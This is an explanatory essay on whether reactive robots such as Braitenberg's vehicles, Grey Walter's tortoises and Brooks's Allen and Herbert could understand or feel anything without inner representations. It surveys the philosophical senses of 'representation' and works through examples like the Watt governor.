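# Sentience and understanding in robots whose behaviour is explained without inner representations

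## The question and the terms it uses

Reactive robots act largely on their present sensor readings. They store little or no information about their surroundings, but some can cross cluttered rooms, avoid walls or steer towards a sound. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists disagree about whether such a robot could have beliefs or aims, understand anything or feel anything. Much of the disagreement concerns inner representations, which are states inside a system that stand for something else and guide behaviour because they do. The standard example is a map held in memory. Engineers can often explain everything a reactive robot does without mentioning any such state, which seems to be a reason to deny that the robot has a mind.

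### Braitenberg's vehicles

The best-known machines in this debate began as a thought experiment. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of small carts, each a little more complicated than the last. Two of the early ones, Vehicles 2a and 2b, have two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving one wheel. A wire runs from each sensor to one motor, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that motor turns. The vehicles have no memory or processor. They differ only in their wiring, which connects each sensor to the motor on the same side in Vehicle 2a and to the motor on the opposite side in Vehicle 2b.

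Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right sensor 0.4. With uncrossed wires, the left wheel runs at 0.8 of full speed and the right wheel at 0.4. The left wheel is faster, so the cart turns right, away from the lamp. With crossed wires, the wheel speeds are swapped and the cart turns left, towards the lamp. If full speed is 10 centimetres a second and the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, either cart moves forward at the average of its wheel speeds, 6 centimetres a second. It rotates at the difference between the wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels, which is 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, a second.

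As Vehicle 2a turns away from the lamp, both sensors receive less light and the cart slows down, so it spends most of its time in dim places. As Vehicle 2b turns towards the lamp, its two sensor readings rise and become equal, and it drives straight at the lamp, speeding up. Braitenberg predicted that people watching would call Vehicle 2a a "COWARD" and Vehicle 2b "AGGRESSIVE, obviously", in a passage quoted in teaching notes from the University of Sussex.

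Reversing the effect of the light gives two more characters. Each motor now runs at full speed in the dark, and each sensor's reading subtracts from that speed. The same lamp on the left produces the following results.

| Vehicle | Wires | Effect of light on motor | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turn | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | uncrossed | speeds it up | 0.8 | 0.4 | away from lamp | coward |
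| 2b | crossed | speeds it up | 0.4 | 0.8 | towards lamp | aggressive |
| 3a | uncrossed | slows it down | 0.2 | 0.6 | towards lamp | loves the lamp |
| 3b | crossed | slows it down | 0.6 | 0.2 | away from lamp | explorer |

Vehicle 3a slows as it approaches a lamp and stops facing it, behaviour that Braitenberg called "quiet admiration". Vehicle 3c has four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter. Braitenberg remarked that an onlooker could hardly help crediting it with "a system of VALUES, and, come to think of it, KNOWLEDGE". The joke has a serious purpose, because the reader has seen the wiring and knows that the builder put in nothing else.

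Braitenberg claimed that such behaviour is much easier to build than to work out from outside. Course notes from Sarah Lawrence College give his name for this principle, the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". A builder can wire up a cart and watch what it does, but an observer who sees only its movements has to guess at the wiring, and cannot confirm the guess by watching because many different mechanisms produce identical behaviour. Swarthmore's *Lab 4* (2007), an undergraduate exercise, quotes Braitenberg's remark that "when we analyze a mechanism we tend to over estimate its complexity". Students had to recruit three people to watch a group of light-following robots for at least five minutes, then check whether these observers used words like "wants" and whether they imagined more machinery than the robots contained.

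Analysing these vehicles can take a long time even when all their wiring is visible. UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024) reports that Braitenberg introduced them in 32 pages, but Scott Hotton and Jeff Yoshimi needed 250 to describe mathematically the paths they can trace. Researchers still use the designs. In *Planet Braitenberg*, Smart (2020) put them into a video-game engine so that friction and gravity could act on them, and *Go Big or Go Home* (2026) describes simulated robots that switch from avoiding a predator to mobbing it.

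### Grey Walter's tortoises

Real machines of this sort predate Braitenberg's book. Around 1949 the physiologist William Grey Walter built two wheeled "tortoises" in Bristol, Elmer and Elsie. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, lists the working parts: a photocell, a touch switch, two "nerve cells" (vacuum tubes), and two motors, one to drive and one to steer. In the dark, the steering motor turned the front wheel and the photocell continuously, so that the tortoise wandered and scanned. A moderate light stopped the steering motor and ran the drive motor at full power. A dazzling light restarted the steering motor, and the tortoise veered off. When the shell struck something, the circuit oscillated between pushing and turning, and light no longer controlled the steering until the tortoise was clear. According to Boden, in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises*, the aim was to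 apply Occam's razor by finding the simplest mechanism that would account for apparently complex behaviour.

One episode shows how a description could attribute far more to a tortoise than its circuit contained. Each tortoise carried a small lamp that was on only while the steering motor ran, at full or half power, in the scanning and dazzle states. In front of a mirror, the photocell picked up the lamp's reflection, which stopped the steering and put the lamp out; the darkness then switched both back on. Walter wrote in 1950 that if an animal flickered and jigged like this, a biologist "would be justified in attributing to it a capacity for self-recognition". Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, doubts that the surviving photograph records any such dance. Elsie had a candle on her back to trace her path. It was far brighter than the lamp, and the track looks more like repeated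 approaches to the candle's reflection, each ending in a bump. Even if the dance did happen as Walter described it, the lamp circuit would explain it without any state that represents the tortoise itself.

Later machines in this line include Rodney Brooks's robots of the 1980s and a robot cricket that steers towards a male cricket's song.

### Sentience, understanding, intentionality and representation

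Sentience is the capacity to have felt experiences, such as pain, pleasure or seeing red. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is "something it is like" to be a creature that has them. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, separates a broad sense, which covers any felt experience, from a narrow one that requires pleasure and pain. Birch (2024), in *The Concept of Sentience*, adopts the narrow sense, in which experiences must feel good or bad to whoever has them, because it is the sense needed for work on animal welfare. The broad sense is more useful for robots, because a machine that saw red would be remarkable even if it felt neither pleasure nor pain. The neuroscientist Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, avoids the word altogether, partly because some writers apply it to mere responsiveness. Vehicle 2a and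 a thermostat are both sentient in that weaker sense, but this is not evidence that they feel anything.

Understanding is a grasp of what something is or means. A person who understands what a lamp is can recognise one when it is off, knows that unplugging it will darken the room, and can say what it is for. Philosophers dispute whether understanding is more than a suitable range of such abilities. If it is not, then understanding is close to what Seth calls intelligence, which concerns what a system can do, and the difference between a cart and a person may be the range of their abilities.

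Intentionality is the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The word misleads newcomers because it sounds like "intending". Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, stress that intentions are only one kind of intentional state; others include beliefs, hopes, fears and hunches.

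Dennett and Haugeland use a vending machine to show why it is hard to say what an artefact's states are about. The machine, built in the United States, enters a certain physical state whenever a quarter is inserted. Its owner ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight and size. The machine now enters the same state for quarter-balboas, and an American quarter counts as a counterfeit. The mechanism hasn't changed, so what the state is about seems to depend on what the owners want from the machine. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. Many contrast it with the original intentionality of human thought, which supposedly depends on no outside user, though Dennett and Haugeland think the most promising approach is to deny that contrast. The same difficulty arises for Braitenberg's carts, since Vehicle 2b moves in the same way whether its builder meant it to find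 lamps, windows or fires.

An inner representation is a state inside a system that has this kind of aboutness and affects what the system does because of it. A delivery robot with a stored floor plan can set off for a kitchen that it cannot see. If the plan is out of date, the robot drives into a new wall, and the error in the plan explains the crash. Vehicle 2a has nothing comparable to this plan. Once the lamp is off and the motors have settled, its circuit is no different from that of a cart that was never exposed to a lamp. While the lamp is on, the current in the wire varies with the brightness, but it is contested whether this makes the current a representation.

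### Feeling without understanding, and understanding without feeling

Sentience and understanding are conceptually separate, and a system might in principle have either one alone. People tend to assume that the two occur together. Seth's explanation is that people know they are conscious and think they are intelligent, so they expect the two to go together in other systems.

Understanding may be possible without sentience. *Artificial Persons* (2026) defends a strong version of this view, arguing that an AI with no feelings could in principle have the two moral powers that the philosopher John Rawls ascribed to persons, namely a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a view of what is worth having in life. The argument is conceptual and does not claim that any present system clearly has either power. Desire poses a difficulty for it, because on some theories wanting something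 is partly being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, so a being with no feelings would want nothing. How much mental life is possible without sentience therefore depends on one's theory of each mental state.

To illustrate sentience without understanding, Birch asks the reader to conceive of experiences that occur wholly in the moment, with no thought, memory or lasting self. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nerve nets produced something like this, a raw feeling with no content, comparable to static on a television. Nobody can ask those animals what they felt, but the idea is coherent, which is all the conceptual point requires. In practice, sentience and understanding may be less independent. Seth's example is regret, which, unlike plain disappointment, seems to require the ability to compare what one did with what one might have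 done.

The distinction between sentience and understanding also matters morally. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch cites Jeremy Bentham's remark that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. A robot that felt pain but understood nothing would have a moral claim on people that a clever robot without feelings might lack.

### The argument against robot minds

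A simple argument would settle the matter for any robot of Braitenberg's kind:

1. A full explanation of the robot's behaviour needs no inner representations.
2. Nobody should attribute to the robot what that explanation does not need.
3. Understanding and sentience both require inner representations.

Therefore the robot neither understands nor feels anything.

The conclusion is slightly stronger than the premises support. Premises 1 and 2 show at most that nobody is entitled to attribute inner representations to the robot, not that it has none. To close this gap, premise 2 has to mean that a thing's absence from a full explanation is good evidence that it is absent. That principle is reasonable for a ghost supposed to be operating a machine, but it is much less clear that it holds for feelings.

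Rejecting premise 1 means showing that the explanation has overlooked a representation or merely renamed it. A critic might argue that the current in the wire is already a representation, or might try to prove that any system which copes well enough with its surroundings must contain a model of them, whether or not its designer intended one. Braitenberg's point about hidden mechanisms counts against basing premise 1 on observation alone, because a cart with a map and a cart without one could make the same movements. The premise is safest when someone has examined the robot's internal mechanism or built it.

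Premise 2 depends heavily on the word "need". John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, thought that "ascribing beliefs to simple thermostats is unnecessary for the study of thermostats", since anyone can understand how they work without it. But Thellman and Ziemke report that he also thought a reasonably brief account of a more complicated machine's state may require mental terms or something very like them. An engineer could in principle trace every move of a chess program through its circuits, so if "need" means need in principle, the program has no beliefs about the board. Similarly, a physiologist might one day trace every movement of a person with a burnt hand from nerve to muscle without using the word "pain", yet the person would still be in pain. Someone who rejects premise 2 will say that explaining behaviour is only one of the grounds for attributing a mental state.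 Its defender has to say why the person differs from the chess program, perhaps because the physiologist's account includes the pain under another name.

Premise 3 combines two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. Rejecting the claim about understanding requires showing that understanding something can consist in dealing with it skilfully, without an inner representation of it. To reject the claim about sentience, one would have to show that a creature can feel without representing anything. If Ginsburg and Jablonka's contentless static is even possible, the definition of sentience does not by itself make representation necessary, so anyone who holds the premise must support it with a theory of what experience is.

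### Four questions about mental talk

Disputes about robots often go wrong because the parties are answering different questions. Thellman and Ziemke criticise experimental researchers for switching between whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing those states helps anyone predict what a robot will do. For the argument above, it is convenient to combine the second and third questions into one about what people do, and to add a question about mechanism. Vehicle 2a, the "coward", can serve as the test case for the resulting four questions.

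The mental description is useful up to a point. Someone who thinks of Vehicle 2a as afraid of light will correctly expect it to end up in dim corners. But if the lamp is directly ahead, both sensors give the same reading, both wheels turn at the same speed, and the cart drives straight at the lamp and may hit it. This can be predicted from the wiring diagram but not from the idea that the cart is afraid. For more complicated machines, the mental description may be the better predictor, which is the basis of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

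People clearly do talk this way, but this is weak evidence about robots. Thellman and Ziemke point out that viewers readily explain Donald Duck's behaviour by saying he is angry, even though they know a drawing has no mental states.

*Is the description true?* The previous two answers don't settle this, because a false description can still predict well and a true one might not help. We can predict a cartoon's plot by attributing desires to characters that have none. And even if Vehicle 2a did have some faint feeling in bright light, its wiring diagram would still be the better guide to where it goes next.

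*What inside the machine would make it true?* According to Premise 3, the machine must at least have inner representations. Functionalists instead hold that a suitable organisation of causes and effects is enough, whatever the system is made of. Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. If he is right, giving Vehicle 2a a map of the room would bring it no closer to feeling anything.

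## What counts as an inner representation

Whether premise 1 is true of a robot depends on how much a state must do to count as a representation. If the varying current in Vehicle 2a's wires counts, premise 1 is false of that cart, because nobody can explain its turns without mentioning the current. If a representation has to be something like a stored floor plan, the premise is true. Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word in at least five senses, so people who seem to disagree about a robot may just mean different things by it.

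### Covariation and indicators

In the weakest sense, which requires only covariation, a state represents whatever it reliably changes with. One can test for this by changing the thing supposedly represented and checking whether the state changes too. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, gives the example of a mercury thermometer, whose column rises and falls with the temperature. Almost everything passes this test. The depth of a puddle varies with recent rainfall, but few people would say that a puddle is about rain in the way that a belief can be. One reason is that a puddle can't be wrong about rain, since a puddle that is deep because a pipe has burst just has a different cause.

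To count as a representation, an indicator must also have the function of carrying information. Some other process, its "user", relies on the state because of what it indicates, and the state is there because of this reliance, through natural selection in an animal or the designer's purpose in a machine. The test is whether the state could be wrong. Bechtel borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of a radiation alarm that has only ever given false alarms because there has never been a leak. Its alarms still represent leaks, so an indicator need not covary at all with what it represents.

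Function also helps to settle what a state represents. In 1959, researchers found cells in the frog's retina that fire faster when small, blob-like shapes move across the frog's view. If covariation alone settled the matter, these cells would represent small moving blobs. Bechtel calls them bug detectors because the frog responds to their firing in a way suited to catching bugs. On this reading, the signal is wrong when the frog snaps at a drifting scrap of leaf.

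Vehicle 2a's wires probably pass this test too, since the builder fitted the sensors to make the motors depend on light. They also satisfy a definition proposed for symbols by Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. X designates Y relative to a process if, when the process takes X as input, its behaviour depends on Y. The motor takes the current as input, and its speed depends on the lamp.

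### Webb's objection to the weak sense

Barbara Webb, who built the robot cricket, thinks calling such states representations explains very little. In *View From the Boundary* (2001), she distinguishes causal from intentional representation. In intentional representation, somebody who can experience two things uses one to stand for the other. For example, a neuroscientist uses the letters "LGN" for the lateral geniculate nucleus, a part of the brain that receives signals from the eyes, and can both hear the letters and look at the nucleus. In causal representation, one state only passes on the effects of another. Cells in the eye pass retinal activity to the LGN, but the LGN has no separate access to the retina, so it cannot check the signals it receives.

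An ant can use a pattern of landmarks to represent the position of its nest, because it senses both the landmarks and the nest. It does not sense its own neurons, so their firing may represent the landmarks to a researcher who can observe both, but not to the ant.

The hypothesis that intentional representations inside an insect control its behaviour is controversial. The claim that causal representations control behaviour means only that activity in the nervous system helps to control it, which, as Webb points out, nobody doubted. This weaker sense of "representation" can also mislead researchers. In the robot cricket, one neuron's firing rate matched the robot's preferences among songs so well that the neuron looked like a song recogniser, but the firing rate played no part in producing the behaviour.

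Webb argues convincingly against the covariation sense, but the intentional sense, taken strictly, excludes too much. A delivery robot cannot inspect its floor plan the way it inspects a corridor, and people cannot perceive the neurons that store their memories of home. If a system must be able to perceive its own representations, premise 1 is nearly true of people as well as carts. There is room between the two senses for inner states that do more than pass on a signal but that their owner never perceives.

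### Stand-ins, maps and symbols

An inner representation, in the sense of a stand-in, is a state that guides behaviour when the thing it stands for is out of reach. A state can be tested for this role by removing the thing and checking whether the state persists and still steers the system correctly. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, cites a definition of this kind by the philosopher John Haugeland. On that definition, a representational system coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present by having something else stand in for it, and the stand-in belongs to a general scheme of representation.

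Storing a signal is not enough to make it an inner representation. Suppose someone adds a component to Vehicle 2b that holds its last sensor readings for five seconds after the light goes out. A distant lamp fails when it is 46 degrees to the cart's left. The cart keeps turning left at 23 degrees a second, so it faces the lamp after two seconds but has turned 69 degrees past it after five. The stored readings became out of date as soon as the cart moved. A better circuit would store the lamp's direction and subtract the cart's rotation from it. The stored value would reach zero when the cart faced the lamp, and the cart could then straighten up and drive towards the lamp even though it could no longer detect it.

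Something inside a system counts as a map or model if the relations between its parts match relations in the world and the system uses that match. Suppose a delivery robot's map places the kitchen 3 metres east of its charging dock and the printer 4 metres north of the dock. The robot can calculate that the kitchen and the printer are 5 metres apart and drive straight from one to the other, although it has never made the trip. Another robot might store only two routes from the dock, one to the kitchen and one to the printer, each as a fixed series of motor commands. It could also reach the kitchen without seeing it, but it would have to return to the dock before going to the printer.

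An explicit symbol is a separate item that several processes can read, and the test for one is whether processes with different jobs all use it. If the delivery robot records once that the kitchen door is shut, its route planner, battery manager and speech program can all consult the record, and changing the record affects all three. A symbol need not resemble what it stands for, and a map might serve only one process, so a system could have either without the other. Explicit symbols come last because they make a representation available to tasks well beyond the one that first required it.

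Even a computer's symbols may not represent anything by themselves. Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, discusses a circuit that outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the circuit computes AND, since its output is true only when both inputs are. If 5 volts means "false", the same circuit computes OR, since its output is false only when both inputs are. Nothing in the circuit makes one reading more correct than the other, so Dewhurst concludes that an outside observer has to supply the content of a computer's states, as with the vending machine shipped to Panama.

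If that is right, premise 1 is true of practically every machine, including one that stores a floor plan, because an engineer could explain all of its behaviour from the voltages. A map is harder to reinterpret than a single circuit, because its geometry fits few places. But a plan of one storey fits an identical storey above it equally well, so its structure alone does not determine which storey it represents.

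### Tacit information

A system can also embody information without a separate item that carries it. The crossed wires of Vehicle 2b embody the fact that turning towards the brighter side brings a lamp closer. In Webb's robot cricket, a fixed delay in the hearing circuit makes the robot respond best to songs at about 4.7 kilohertz. Dennett describes a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early, though no line of its code specifies that aim.

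Tacit information differs from all five kinds of representation because no particular state carries it. The delay in the robot's hearing stays the same whatever song is playing, so it doesn't even covary with the songs. No process reads the delay, and it cannot stand in for a song that has stopped. To change what the robot responds to, an engineer would have to rebuild the hearing circuit, whereas changing a symbol means editing a record. A cricket species that evolved a different song would presumably evolve different ears, so ears and songs do covary over many generations, but no individual cricket contains a state that tracks this. Every working robot embodies some tacit information, so premise 1 is plausible only if tacit information does not count as representation.

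### The Watt governor

The most discussed test case is James Watt's eighteenth-century governor, which keeps a steam engine's flywheel at a steady speed while the steam pressure and the load vary. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

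In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed Watt's governor as a model of how minds might work without representations. For contrast, he described a computerised governor. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (Hutson, 2021) sets out its steps. It would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the necessary changes in pressure and valve setting, adjust the valve, and begin again. This device would store a value for the speed, whereas Watt's governor stores no values and has no sequence of steps.

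Van Gelder prefers to describe the governor with equations. Let θ be the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the speed of the spindle in radians a second, l the length of the arms in metres, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and r the amount of friction. If θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes and θ″ is the rate at which θ′ changes, then:

θ″ = ω² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

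The three terms give the outward effect of the spinning, the pull of gravity and the drag of friction. When the arms hold steady, θ″ and θ′ are zero and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(lω²). With arms half a metre long, the steady angle is 57 degrees at 6 radians a second and 66 degrees at 7. A second equation describes how the engine's speed changes, which depends on the valve setting and therefore on θ, so the speed and the angle continuously affect each other.

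Van Gelder's deepest reason for saying that nothing in the governor represents anything is that the arm angle and the flywheel's speed continuously determine each other. He argues that the relation of standing for something is too simple to describe this. Bechtel replies that one thing can stand in for another while also affecting it. The arm angle carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve uses that information to change the speed.

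Van Gelder also denies that the angle properly correlates with the speed, because the arms lag behind. Suppose the load lightens and the spindle jumps from 6 to 7 radians a second. When the rising arms pass 60 degrees, they are at the steady angle for about 6.3 radians a second. Bechtel treats this as a temporary misrepresentation, which an indicator's function allows for. Van Gelder adds that correlation would not be enough for representation anyway. Bechtel agrees, but says that the valve's use of the angle supplies what is missing.

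Van Gelder and Bechtel disagree most sharply about explanation. Van Gelder observes that standard accounts of Watt's governor never mention representations. According to Bechtel, this is only because the device is so simple that people see the connection between arm angle and speed at once. A flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to put the speed into a form that could. Anyone who did not understand the governor would first need to learn that the arm angle registers the speed.

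Bechtel's replies succeed if being an indicator is enough to be a representation, because the arm angle has a function and a user and can be wrong. They are less convincing as an argument that explaining the governor requires representations. The equations predict what the governor will do without describing the angle as standing for anything. Describing it that way helps a person understand the design, but this is similar to Webb's example, in which a neuron's firing stands in for a landmark to the researcher.

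Hutson suggests that people resist calling the arm angle a representation because the arms physically force the valve shut, whereas a representation is useful for the information it carries. On this view, the angle is still a representation, because an engineer could convey the same information to the valve in a different way.

### Ramsey's demand

The philosopher William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that a theory positing representations must explain what makes them function as representations within the system. A state does not qualify just because it responds to something and then causes the right behaviour. Ramsey compares such a state to the firing pin of a gun, which links the pull of the trigger to the shot. The pin's movement varies reliably with the trigger's, and a designer put it there for that reason, but calling it a representation of the trigger adds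 nothing to an account of how guns work. The comparison is also a problem for Hutson's test, since an electrical device could do the pin's job.

By Ramsey's standard, most detectors are just causal links, as the wires of Vehicle 2a and the arms of the governor would be. Maps and models can qualify as representations. The delivery robot's direct trip from kitchen to printer succeeds because the distances on its map match those in the building, and an explanation that left out the match would not show why the calculation works.

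Those who count detectors as representations can answer that explaining mistakes, such as the frog's snap at a leaf, requires representation. Ramsey's side can reply that the leaf set off the same cells as a bug would, and the cells set off the snap. That account covers everything the frog did, but it leaves out the fact that the snap was a mistake. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a full explanation of behaviour has to include its success or failure.

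### Tasks that seem to need representations

In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued against generalising from governors and insect-like robots. As Facchin reconstructs their argument, they accepted that these systems manage without representations, but held that this is possible only because the systems' surroundings supply a signal that can drive the behaviour directly. They called other tasks "representation-hungry" because those tasks concern things that are absent or abstract.

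Absent things supply no usable signal. In Clark and Toribio's example, a high-ranking female macaque tends to support, in fights, the monkeys that groom her. Other macaques avoid fighting a monkey they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has ended, so they seem to have stored something about it. Things that are abstract, in this special sense, do supply signals, but no single signal identifies them. Facchin's example is the Pope's belongings. A ring, a robe and a staff look nothing alike, so anyone who responds to them as the Pope's must first group very different inputs together. Clark and Toribio claimed only that nobody had yet explained how such tasks could be done without representations, not that it was impossible to do them that way.

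Some tasks that seem to require inner representations can be done without them. In *Computation, cognition, and control*, Holland describes robots that gather many small scattered objects into one pile. They follow three rules, in order of priority: turn away from walls and other robots, back off and turn at random when pushing more than three objects, and otherwise go straight ahead. These rules are sufficient, and the robots need no record of where the pile is because the heaps themselves serve as a memory. A robot that runs into a heap leaves its load there, and a robot can push a very small heap away whole, so objects move from small heaps to large ones.

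People also use their surroundings in this way. Clark (2005), in *Beyond the Flesh*, found the 1994 argument less compelling than before, because much human thought about absent things relies on external substitutes. Someone planning a barn door that does not exist yet can lay a stick on a rough drawing to show where a strut will go, then look at the stick and move it about. The drawing is still a representation, though not an inner one, and the builder must somehow treat it as a drawing of a door. Such drawings therefore reduce the need for inner stand-ins but do not eliminate that need.

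Facchin goes further and argues that the challenge rests on the false assumption that the information needed for representation-hungry tasks is generally missing from the environment. *Representation-hunger reconsidered* objects to the whole strategy, arguing that thinking about absent and abstract things requires representations only if more basic kinds of cognition do. This seems too strong, since a lasting inner record has a function in the macaques that nothing in the governor has, whether or not we call it a representation.

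Clark and the philosopher Rick Grush proposed in 1999 that the simplest full representation is a forward model, or emulator, which predicts the sensory results of a system's own actions. Such models are useful in fast movements because, as Holland notes, feedback from the body arrives too late to guide them. When a person reaches quickly for a cup, the brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it to the forward model. The model predicts the sensory feedback from the arm, and the brain can use this prediction to correct the movement before the feedback arrives. In a passage Holland quotes, Clark and Grush reserved the word "cognizers" for systems that use models "in place of directly operating upon the world".

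A forward model passes the stand-in test and meets Ramsey's demand, since it is useful only to the extent that its workings match those of the body. It need not contain explicit symbols. The version of Vehicle 2b that subtracts its own rotation from the lamp's stored direction has a very small forward model. During a fast reach, however, the arm is still present, and only the feedback from it is late. The case for representation is stronger if the system can also run the model while the muscles are idle, as a person may do when imagining a reach. The governor cannot do this, because its arms drop as soon as the flywheel stops.

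### The senses that matter to the argument

The argument against robot minds is valid only if "representation" has the same sense in premises 1 and 3. If covariation or indication is enough for representation, premise 1 is false for nearly every robot with a working sensor. If only explicit symbols count, premise 1 is true for Vehicle 2a and some much more capable machines, but premise 3 then implies that no creature feels pain unless it has inner records that several processes can read. Some theories of consciousness come close to this view, but it is a strong assumption to make about animals such as frogs.

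The argument is most promising when it concerns stand-ins and models, which an engineer can look for inside a robot. Vehicle 2a has neither. It is also plausible that understanding what a lamp is requires some way of dealing with lamps that are switched off or in another room. The claim about sentience is harder to support, because a burnt hand is present and sending signals while it hurts. Inner models may still affect what people feel. Holland mentions a patient born without arms who had apparently normal phantom arms from an early age, which suggests that some of the brain's model of the body is innate. But this does not settle whether a creature with no such model could feel anything.

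## Robots built to act without a model of the world

One way to test premise 1 is to go through a robot's mechanism part by part and look for anything that works as a stand-in or a model. Published descriptions of two research robots are detailed enough for this. The robots are Allen, a wheeled machine that Rodney Brooks built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1980s, and Barbara Webb's robot cricket from the 1990s.

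### The robots that Brooks was reacting against

Researchers at SRI in California built the robot Shakey in the late 1960s. Like later robots at Stanford and in Toulouse, it sensed the room, built a two- or three-dimensional model of it and passed the model to a planner, which could work out a path from the model alone. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, recalls that these robots were extremely slow, even with the most powerful computers of the time and specially prepared surroundings. Most of the computing went into perception and model building. Changes in the scene could also cause errors. As the sun moved, shifting shadows caused the Stanford robot to miscalculate its position.

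Brooks wanted robots that would keep working while people walked past and moved the furniture. His slogan was "The world is its own best model". A robot that can remeasure its distance from a wall has little reason to store the previous measurement.

### Allen's three layers

Allen stood about 75 centimetres high and carried a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes. It read them once a second. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes each module of the robot's control program. Each module is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a small, fixed set of states and changes state when a message arrives or a time limit runs out. No module needed more than sixteen states, though each could also store a few values. An input line keeps only the latest message, so messages often get lost. The modules share no memory,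 and none supervises the others.

Brooks arranged the modules in layers and called the design a subsumption architecture. He built and debugged the lowest layer first, then left it alone and added another on top. For a set time, a higher layer can replace a lower module's incoming messages with its own (suppression) or block its outgoing messages (inhibition). If the higher layer breaks down or sends nothing, the lower one carries on as before.

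Allen's lowest layer avoids collisions. One module turns the sonar readings into a list of obstacles with their directions and distances. Another treats each obstacle as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes. Suppose a box is one metre ahead of Allen and a wall is one metre to its left. The box pushes it back and the wall pushes it right with equal force, so Allen turns 135 degrees to the right and moves off. A separate module, Collide, stops the robot if anything is directly in front of it.

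The next layer makes Allen wander. About every ten seconds it generates a new heading, and a module called Avoid treats this heading as a pull and adds it to the pushes. Suppose Allen is in the same corner and the new heading is straight ahead with a pull of 2. The box's push reduces the pull to 1, and the wall still pushes to the right with a force of 1, so Allen sets off 45 degrees to the right instead of retreating. Avoid's command suppresses the lower layer's simpler command to run away.

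The top layer makes Allen explore by stopping the wandering when the robot has been idle for a few seconds and looking for a corridor of free space. Brooks intended to use two cameras for this but had not finished the vision program, so a sonar-based substitute usually chose the most distant point in the room. A module called Pathplan receives the target as an angle to turn and a distance to travel. It sends headings to Avoid in place of the random ones, and Avoid adjusts them to get round obstacles.

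With only the lowest layer running, Allen moved to an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways. With all three layers running, Allen detoured around a person who stepped in front of it and still reached its target. A sonar error sometimes put the target behind a wall. Allen then stopped where the pull of the target balanced the push of the wall, until the top layer detected that the robot was idle and started a new search. Allen hit nothing in several hours of operation, although Brooks admits that the people moving around it had taken care to move slowly.

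### Herbert and the observer

Brooks claimed that such a robot has no central representation of the world, and that only an observer attributes one to it. The best support comes from Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, which Jonathan Connell programmed to collect soda cans from offices. Herbert kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its behaviour modules did not send messages to one another.

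Brooks explains that a laser scanner steered the robot Herbert until it stood in front of a can, but the scanner's module sent no information about the can to the arm. The arm's modules monitored the wheels instead, and when the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to search. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would grip the can and retract its arm as if it had found the can itself. To get home, Herbert followed different turning rules when its fingers were holding something than when they were apart, so the position of its fingers replaced a stored memory that it had already found a can.

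Herbert appeared to plan paths and build maps but did neither. It is a stronger case than Braitenberg's thought experiments because it worked in ordinary offices and did something useful. Apart from the three seconds of stored information, it is about as good an example for premise 1 as a critic could want.

### Stand-ins in Allen's own wiring

Allen is a less clear case, because its designer, rather than an onlooker, spoke of a map. Brooks called its sonar module's output a "robot centered map" in 1986 and an "instantaneous map" elsewhere. The map has one feature of an explicit symbol, since both Collide and the module that adds up the pushes read it. But it does not represent anything absent. New readings replace it a second later, so if someone has taken a box away, the box's entry disappears too.

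The Integrate module is harder to explain without an inner representation. It adds up the turns and distances that the wheel sensors have measured since Allen received its target. Suppose the target was 4 metres straight ahead and people have forced Allen 3 metres to the right. From the total, Pathplan can work out that the target is now 5 metres away, 37 degrees to the left of the original heading, even if somebody is blocking the sonar. If the wheels slip, the total is wrong, and Allen stops in the wrong place without detecting the error. By the earlier test, the total is a stand-in, because it guides the robot towards a place that the sensors may not be registering.

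In that sense of representation, premise 1 is true of Allen's two lower layers and false of the top one. Brooks claimed only that there was no central representation. The wiring supports this, because the total goes to Pathplan and no module combines it with the sonar map to make a picture of the room. But the argument against robot minds depends on the stronger claim in premise 1, that there are no inner representations at all.

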